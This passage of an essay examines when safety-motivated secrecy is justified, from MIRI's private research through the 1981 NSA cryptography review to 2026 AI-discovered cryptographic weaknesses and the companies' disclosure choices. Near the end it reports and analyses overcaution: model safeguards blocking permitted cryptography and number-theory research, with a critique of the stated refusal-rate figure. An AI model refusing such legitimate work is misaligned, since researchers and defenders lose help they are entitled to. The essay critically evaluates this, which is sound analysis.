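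Thomas Kwa, who joined a small team at MIRI in September 2022, gave a more detailed account in an interview, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares mentored the team but did not share most of his detailed ideas about how AI works with it, because he thought they were close to ideas for making AI more capable. He judged that a good team could manage without them, and that this one was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

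The team was also supposed to keep Soares's way of thinking private, for fear that it would spread to other alignment researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up AI there. Because the whole purpose of the project was to learn that way of thinking, Kwa could hardly say anything about his work without wondering which parts came from Soares. Sharing an idea would have required a long conversation about its origin, so the team had little incentive to share anything.

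Kwa concluded, "I think we were overly cautious with infosec", meaning information security. He thought the team had too little evidence for its fears. When its members finally discussed their work with Shlegeris, Shlegeris found many problems with it. Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. He suggested that a group like his should work in public until it starts to produce impressive results, and then go private. He thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so the group would probably have time to switch.

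His teammate Jeremy Gillen found the security rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. Both agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, poor communication with Soares and a schedule that had them meet him only one week in six. The secrecy made those problems harder to notice because the people most likely to point them out were outside the group.

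*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* accepts that governments, or companies acting together, might usefully slow AI down, but objects to individuals leaving the field or keeping safety research private when nobody else is holding back. It argues that this gains a small delay at most, while researchers stop talking freely to one another and the people who build the most powerful systems never see the safety work meant for them. The essay doesn't estimate the delay and leaves readers to judge whether it outweighs these harms.

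A reply to the essay defends withholding in individual cases. Suppose an alignment researcher has an idea that AI developers will certainly discover if it is correct. She can wait for someone else to publish it and then discuss the safety work that depends on it. If the idea is wrong, she has lost very little. This makes sense if she can keep making progress alone in the meantime and the safety work will not take long once the idea is public. The reply's author finds these case-by-case decisions stressful and never learns whether they were right, but prefers them to a blanket policy.

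By 2025 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, and its secrecy had become an issue for donors. One potential supporter asked for a list of what the institute had produced in recent years, with costs, and at least a rough description of any projects too dangerous to explain. A MIRI employee replied that the institute lacked such a list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee thought the large research effort of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing, a judgement that donors could not check without seeing the work.

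### A ladder of disclosure

Most of these policies relied on insiders to decide what the public should see. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a more formal system with four levels as part of a code of practice for safety research.

| Level | What the authors do |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Release the code, the tests, the results and any data they can legally share |
| L1: public with redactions | Leave out prompts, model weights or attack details that would help others build or misuse AI, and record why |
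| L2: controlled access | Give sensitive material to approved people who will try to repeat the work or find flaws in it |
| L3: delayed release | Announce now that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen |

Navaie wants authors to separate the evidence for a safety claim from the means of building the system. Drug companies do something similar when they publish their trial plans and the side effects they found but keep the manufacturing process secret.

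A committee, normally including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, would have to approve each restriction. Before approving it, they would have to write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level applied and when they would reconsider. They would then sign an entry in a public log. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee reviewing the challenge would have to be new members.

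Under Navaie's procedure, researchers would need approval to withhold a project, whereas Conjecture's staff needed the approval of trusted outsiders to publish a private one. His procedure would make it harder for a laboratory to pass off commercial secrecy as caution, and would give outsiders a date on which to ask again about publication.

However, no level of the ladder lets authors hide the fact that they withheld material. Even at L3, the log lists what kinds of material they left out. This is reasonable for a company that says its model is safe to release, because the public needs to know what evidence is missing. It suits MIRI's old research much less well, because MIRI was asking nobody to rely on its unfinished theories, and developers could have learned from a log entry where to look. Navaie believes that announcing a restriction and its basic reasons does not defeat its purpose,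 but Google's experience with its quantum circuits suggests that an announcement sometimes can.

Navaie tested another part of the code, a scoring system for research practices, on eight alignment papers. Raters agreed well on the scores (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the test could not show whether a committee would make good decisions about dangerous results. He also recognises that the first laboratory to adopt the code would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to document and defend its secrets and its competitors would not.

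## When companies and governments decide what to withhold

Alignment researchers mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. The US government has long wanted a say in what cryptographers publish, because the same mathematics protects its secrets and those of countries it spies on. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, tried to influence what academics published. In 2026 it became involved in a similar dispute over the work of AI companies.

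### The review scheme of 1981

Until the mid-1970s, few people outside governments did serious research on codes. Then academics at Stanford and MIT published the first systems of public-key cryptography, which let strangers communicate in secret without first agreeing on a key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that discussing such work at international meetings might break the law on weapons exports. Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously, and Martin Hellman, a professor there, presented his students' papers for them that October. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an invention that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was trying to patent, but withdrew it after protests.

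Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, feared that published research would lead foreign governments to adopt codes his agency could not read, or would expose weaknesses in American ones. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer.

The NSA had been interested in a law making review compulsory, but in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. The agency would invite authors to send it papers on cryptography before publication, and would explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. If the two sides disagreed, a committee of five would give its opinion, which the author could ignore and still publish. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from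 names put forward by the head of the National Academy of Sciences.

Davida wrote a dissent, which *Communications of the ACM* printed with the group's report that July. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that ordinary people and businesses needed good cryptography to protect their records. He also argued that restraints would hold American researchers back while researchers elsewhere continued their work. He thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

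Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA. If they sent drafts to colleagues at the same time, the agency could comment but had little chance of stopping the results from spreading. Other researchers ignored the scheme, and it faded during the 1980s. The NSA had to persuade each author separately, in peacetime, whereas the wartime fission committee had worked through a handful of journal editors.

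Companies were easier to persuade. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, on fast ways to encrypt data. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But someone who had reviewed the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

### The findings of late 2026

By 2026 AI companies were doing some of the most advanced work on codebreaking. Jim VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they had been talking privately with the US government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

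The first results to become public concerned the *post-quantum* systems that NIST, the US standards agency, has approved to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Two of these systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either system means solving a problem such as finding the grid point closest to a given position.

On November 16 Anthropic privately showed several outside cryptographers results about lattices that it had obtained with AI. The main result was a quantum attack on some lattices with extra structure, the kind that NIST's two standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers formed to review such discoveries, explains why the attack did not break the standards. The work the attack requires grows much more slowly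 with the size of the system than experts had believed, but at the sizes people use, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack on a system of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). The new attack is far faster when n is 4,096, taking 2^1,728 steps instead of 2^4,096, but far slower when n is 256, taking 2^512 steps instead of 2^256.

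Anthropic published the results on November 30, and CIRG released its assessment the same day. The secret had partly leaked by then. Mallory Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When* that *Nature* ran a story on November 26 speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic post then directed people to CIRG's new website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* adds that company employees had posted vague hints and that some researchers claimed to have seen the findings.

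Two days later, in a separate warning, the NSA advised operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity (CISA) said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the systems or the companies, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the call to switch. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare".

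On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they were the ones who had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

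### Why Anthropic published only one set

The lattice attack was a poor candidate for withholding. Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it, and anyone who had one would do better with an older attack. Defenders can use the details now, because governments and companies are still deciding how to adopt the new standards. CIRG advised them to choose the highest security level each application can support, to combine systems based on different mathematics, and to make each system easy to replace. Other researchers can now try to improve the attack before the whole internet depends on the systems it targets. Because of the two weeks of private review, an expert assessment came out with the papers.

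The unnamed weaknesses are in cryptography that people already rely on. Defenders such as banks can protect themselves without understanding the weaknesses by switching to the new standards, which rest on different mathematics. Publishing the method would therefore help attackers more than defenders, at least until most users have switched.

This explanation is an inference, since the companies gave no reason for treating the two sets of results differently. They did say that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The lack of an immediate threat makes secrecy harder to justify unless the companies expect someone to improve the attacks soon. CIRG expects the published lattice attack to be improved soon.

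### Reading the joint statement as a disclaimer

The statement meets some of the standards for a useful disclaimer. It tells readers what the companies are leaving out, whom they informed and what defenders should do. But it doesn't name the affected systems or give a date for releasing anything, and readers have to take most of its claims on trust.

| What the companies say | What outsiders can check |
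|---|---|
| They separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Britain's cyber agency confirmed a discovery, but nobody has published the mathematics |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Nothing, without knowing what the weaknesses are |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | US and British agencies agree, but have published no evidence |
| They reported the weaknesses "promptly" | Nothing, because they are withholding the dates |
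| They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 | Which encryption their public websites use, but not what they use internally |
| They are adding safeguards to their models | Whether the models on sale refuse such requests, but not the internal ones |

The closest thing to outside confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. His agency has the expertise to judge and did not make the discovery. But it had learned of the discovery from the NSA, and Whitehouse did not say whether his staff had checked the mathematics.

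The companies could have offered more evidence. Google had attached a zero-knowledge proof to its withheld quantum circuits, and Anthropic had published hashes of its undisclosed software flaws in April. Publishing a hash of its findings would have let each company prove later what it knew on December 5, without revealing anything about the method. If an attack were practical, the companies could also prove it by recovering the private key to a public test system. However, that would reveal which system was weak, and the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat suggests that the attacks may still need too much computing power to demonstrate this way.

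Withholding the dates can make it harder for outsiders to estimate how long the secret might last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could do so soon. But they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, the gap between the two discoveries would give outsiders a rough idea of how long rediscovery takes. The dates would also show how long the government knew before it warned the public.

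### How people filled in the missing details

Some readers thought the December 2 warning was about the lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the two, and the companies had to deny the connection on December 5. The confusion could have done real damage, because anyone who thought the NSA was worried about lattices would have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones and might have put off the switch the agency was recommending.

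Others tried to work out which systems were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several guesses from the first day. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thought that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed, but that RSA might do as a stopgap. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, and nobody had mentioned that. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using either RSA or elliptic curves. If Prince was right, an engineer who acted on Valsorda's guess and moved a system from elliptic curves to RSA would have wasted the work.

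By December 7, *The New York Times* had identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, according to Paul Grubbs's chronology in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). Withholding the name had kept it secret for five days at most. Researchers looking for the weakness now had a much smaller area to search, while defenders still had no official advice on which systems to replace first.

The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, also fell dramatically after the warning, as Reuters reported in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Tsai quotes a report that 200 bitcoins left four old wallets within hours. Nobody had used the wallets since bitcoin's first year, and the coins went to newer types of address. Moving old coins to safer addresses may have been sensible, but people who sold in a panic did so without knowing whether the weakness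 affected bitcoin. Eric Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Knodel thinks people should have waited for the lattice papers instead of speculating about the earlier rumours, and that in some cases "responsible communication means waiting to communicate". CIRG existed to give calm advice, yet when its website appeared, people became convinced that something terrible had happened. Her advice suits the lattice results, because the wait was short and ended with papers that anyone could read. It is harder to follow for the other discoveries, which have no publication date. If the NSA had waited, other organisations would have bought and installed systems that it already knew were weak.

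### Whether the delay is long enough

The companies' main argument is that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but promised to finish by the middle of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Most other organisations will need longer. According to Otto, an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. American and British authorities want everyone to switch by the start of 2031, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

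A rival could catch up much sooner. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects others to need closer to 12 months to make such discoveries, and quotes an investor who estimates six to nine. Even Anthropic and OpenAI would still be moving their systems after 90 days. They would have finished after 12 months, but many banks, hospitals and government offices would not. Secrecy alone therefore cannot protect everyone until they have switched, but it can protect those who act quickly, and the warning gives the rest a reason to start.

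The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. New encryption does not protect messages they have already copied, so each month that the method for breaking the old encryption stays secret helps protect those messages.

### Stopping the research as well

By early December the argument had shifted from whether to publish results to whether to look for them. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause such work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Reuters' two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused. They said Google stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

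The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. Researchers at AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would limit what customers could do with their models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI down. It said it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies.

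A first look resembles the 1981 scheme, but authors in 1981 could refuse, and could put their case to a committee where the NSA had chosen only a minority of the members. Nobody has described equivalent options for 2026. The clearances and the pause go further because they apply before there is anything to publish, whereas the fission committee held back papers while the experiments continued.

The case for a pause is that a discovery can't be stolen before it is made, and that fewer people learn a dangerous method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". Mowshowitz agrees that the government should decide. He rejects the common objection that mathematics can't be banned, since governments have restricted some of it for decades. But he estimates that a pause would gain only a few months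 to two years. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a thief could steal one and have it do the research. A pause also stops companies from learning what is about to break and warning everyone else.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports giving defenders time to prepare before a discovery becomes public, but wants to keep this separate from slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and that adversaries will keep trying even if legitimate researchers stop. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which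 would be odd if they had willingly stopped the same kind of research.

The lattice papers support her argument. The project that produced the new attack found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers. It also strengthened the theory behind lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A ban on looking for attacks would have prevented this reassurance as well as the discovery of the new attack, at a time when everyone needed to know whether the replacements were sound.

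Daniel Castro (2026) makes a related case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. His first example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device proposed by the US government in 1993 that would have let officials read messages when they had authorisation. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. Castro's other example is a method for generating random numbers that NIST had adopted as a standard. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, including by influencing that standard, and NIST withdrew it.

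These cases bear most directly on who gets the first look at a result. An agency that both breaks codes and protects them may prefer to use a new weakness before anyone repairs it. After the botulinum dispute, Paul Keim wanted a neutral third party to hold dangerous data, and the NSA is not neutral about cryptography. Its public warning in December is some evidence that it put defence ahead of spying in this case, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept other weaknesses secret.

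### Limits on what users may ask

Most cryptographers do not work at AI companies, but many now use AI models. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced on December 8 that customers could no longer use its model Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The rule covers the post-quantum standards as well as the older systems, and applies even to customers in the company's programme for verified security professionals. Customers can still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code.

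Anthropic admits that its safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. It expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on one of its models, Claude Opus. But that figure is a share of all sessions, and hardly any sessions involve research on cryptography. If one in 10,000 did, the safeguards could affect almost 60% of them without exceeding the company's figure.

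Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, calls the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad limits would be a disaster for public research. He argues that engineers need the best models to find vulnerable systems and design replacements, and that they would lose that help just as the government was telling them to hurry. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, small ones to go without, and academics to move abroad or join AI companies, where they would work in secret. He has already heard from colleagues whose ordinary research requests were refused. His evidence is anecdotal, since the limits were only hours old when he wrote, and his forecasts about academic careers are guesses. But Anthropic's own admission supports his point that the safeguards can block defensive work.

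If the aim is to stop attackers, a limit on users is easier to justify than a pause inside the companies, because the companies can keep looking for weaknesses and warn everyone else. Imposing both would leave the search to foreign laboratories and people using models without such limits. On the same day, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. That would allow the search to continue, but the public would depend on the government to report what it found.

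### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

A company that keeps a method secret to protect the public also keeps it from its competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as grounds for leaving the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical report. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

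Publication review can serve either purpose too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the aim was to protect Google's lead, and one of them said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. The company was also reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and contributing to research.

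Companies may also hold back results that embarrass them. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had started an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, such as systems that guess people's feelings, and had told some authors to avoid describing its technology negatively. The public may well need a paper on the harms of a company's own product, yet its authors and the company's lawyers could both call withholding it responsible.

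Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives for withholding results, so the most useful thing they can check is who else knows the details. A company worried about misuse should want defenders to know, including those at rival companies, while a company protecting a commercial lead has no reason to tell anyone.

An end date for withholding research helps only if it depends on the danger. DeepMind's six-month delay had an end date, but six months is useful for staying ahead of competitors and is unrelated to how long anyone needs to build a defence. A security researcher who waits until 30 days after a patch to publish has chosen a date that makes sense only as a precaution.

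Readers can also ask whether the missing details are relevant to the stated danger, and whether the company gives up anything by keeping them secret. Knowing what hardware trained GPT-4 would have helped a rival laboratory far more than a fraudster. A company that turns away paying customers to prevent misuse gives better evidence of concern than one that merely keeps a valuable method to itself.

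| Case | Who else knew | End date | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's design, 2023 | OpenAI planned to tell some outside advisers | None | Criticism from researchers |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers, 2025 | No outside defenders, as far as the report shows | Six months, whatever the paper | Less credit for its researchers |
| The cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | The US government; Britain's cyber agency and Cloudflare received briefings | None | Blocked requests and a faster, more expensive switch |

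By these checks, commercial secrecy is unlikely to have been the main motive for withholding the weaknesses in December 2026. Neither company sells attacks on encryption, and both reported the weaknesses to a government that could restrict their research. Publicity is more plausible as a secondary motive. A warning that an unreleased model has found flaws in the internet's defences also advertises the model, as OpenAI's critics said of GPT-2, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19.

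The missing end date is the weakest part of the companies' case. They could hardly promise to publish everything in 2027, when many organisations will still be using the old systems. But they could commit to reviewing the decision in public every six months, as OpenAI promised with GPT-2, and to naming the affected systems once the largest internet companies have replaced them. They could also give the full findings to cryptographers who work for neither the companies nor the NSA. CIRG's members had already reviewed one set of Anthropic's results in confidence and published their assessment two weeks later.
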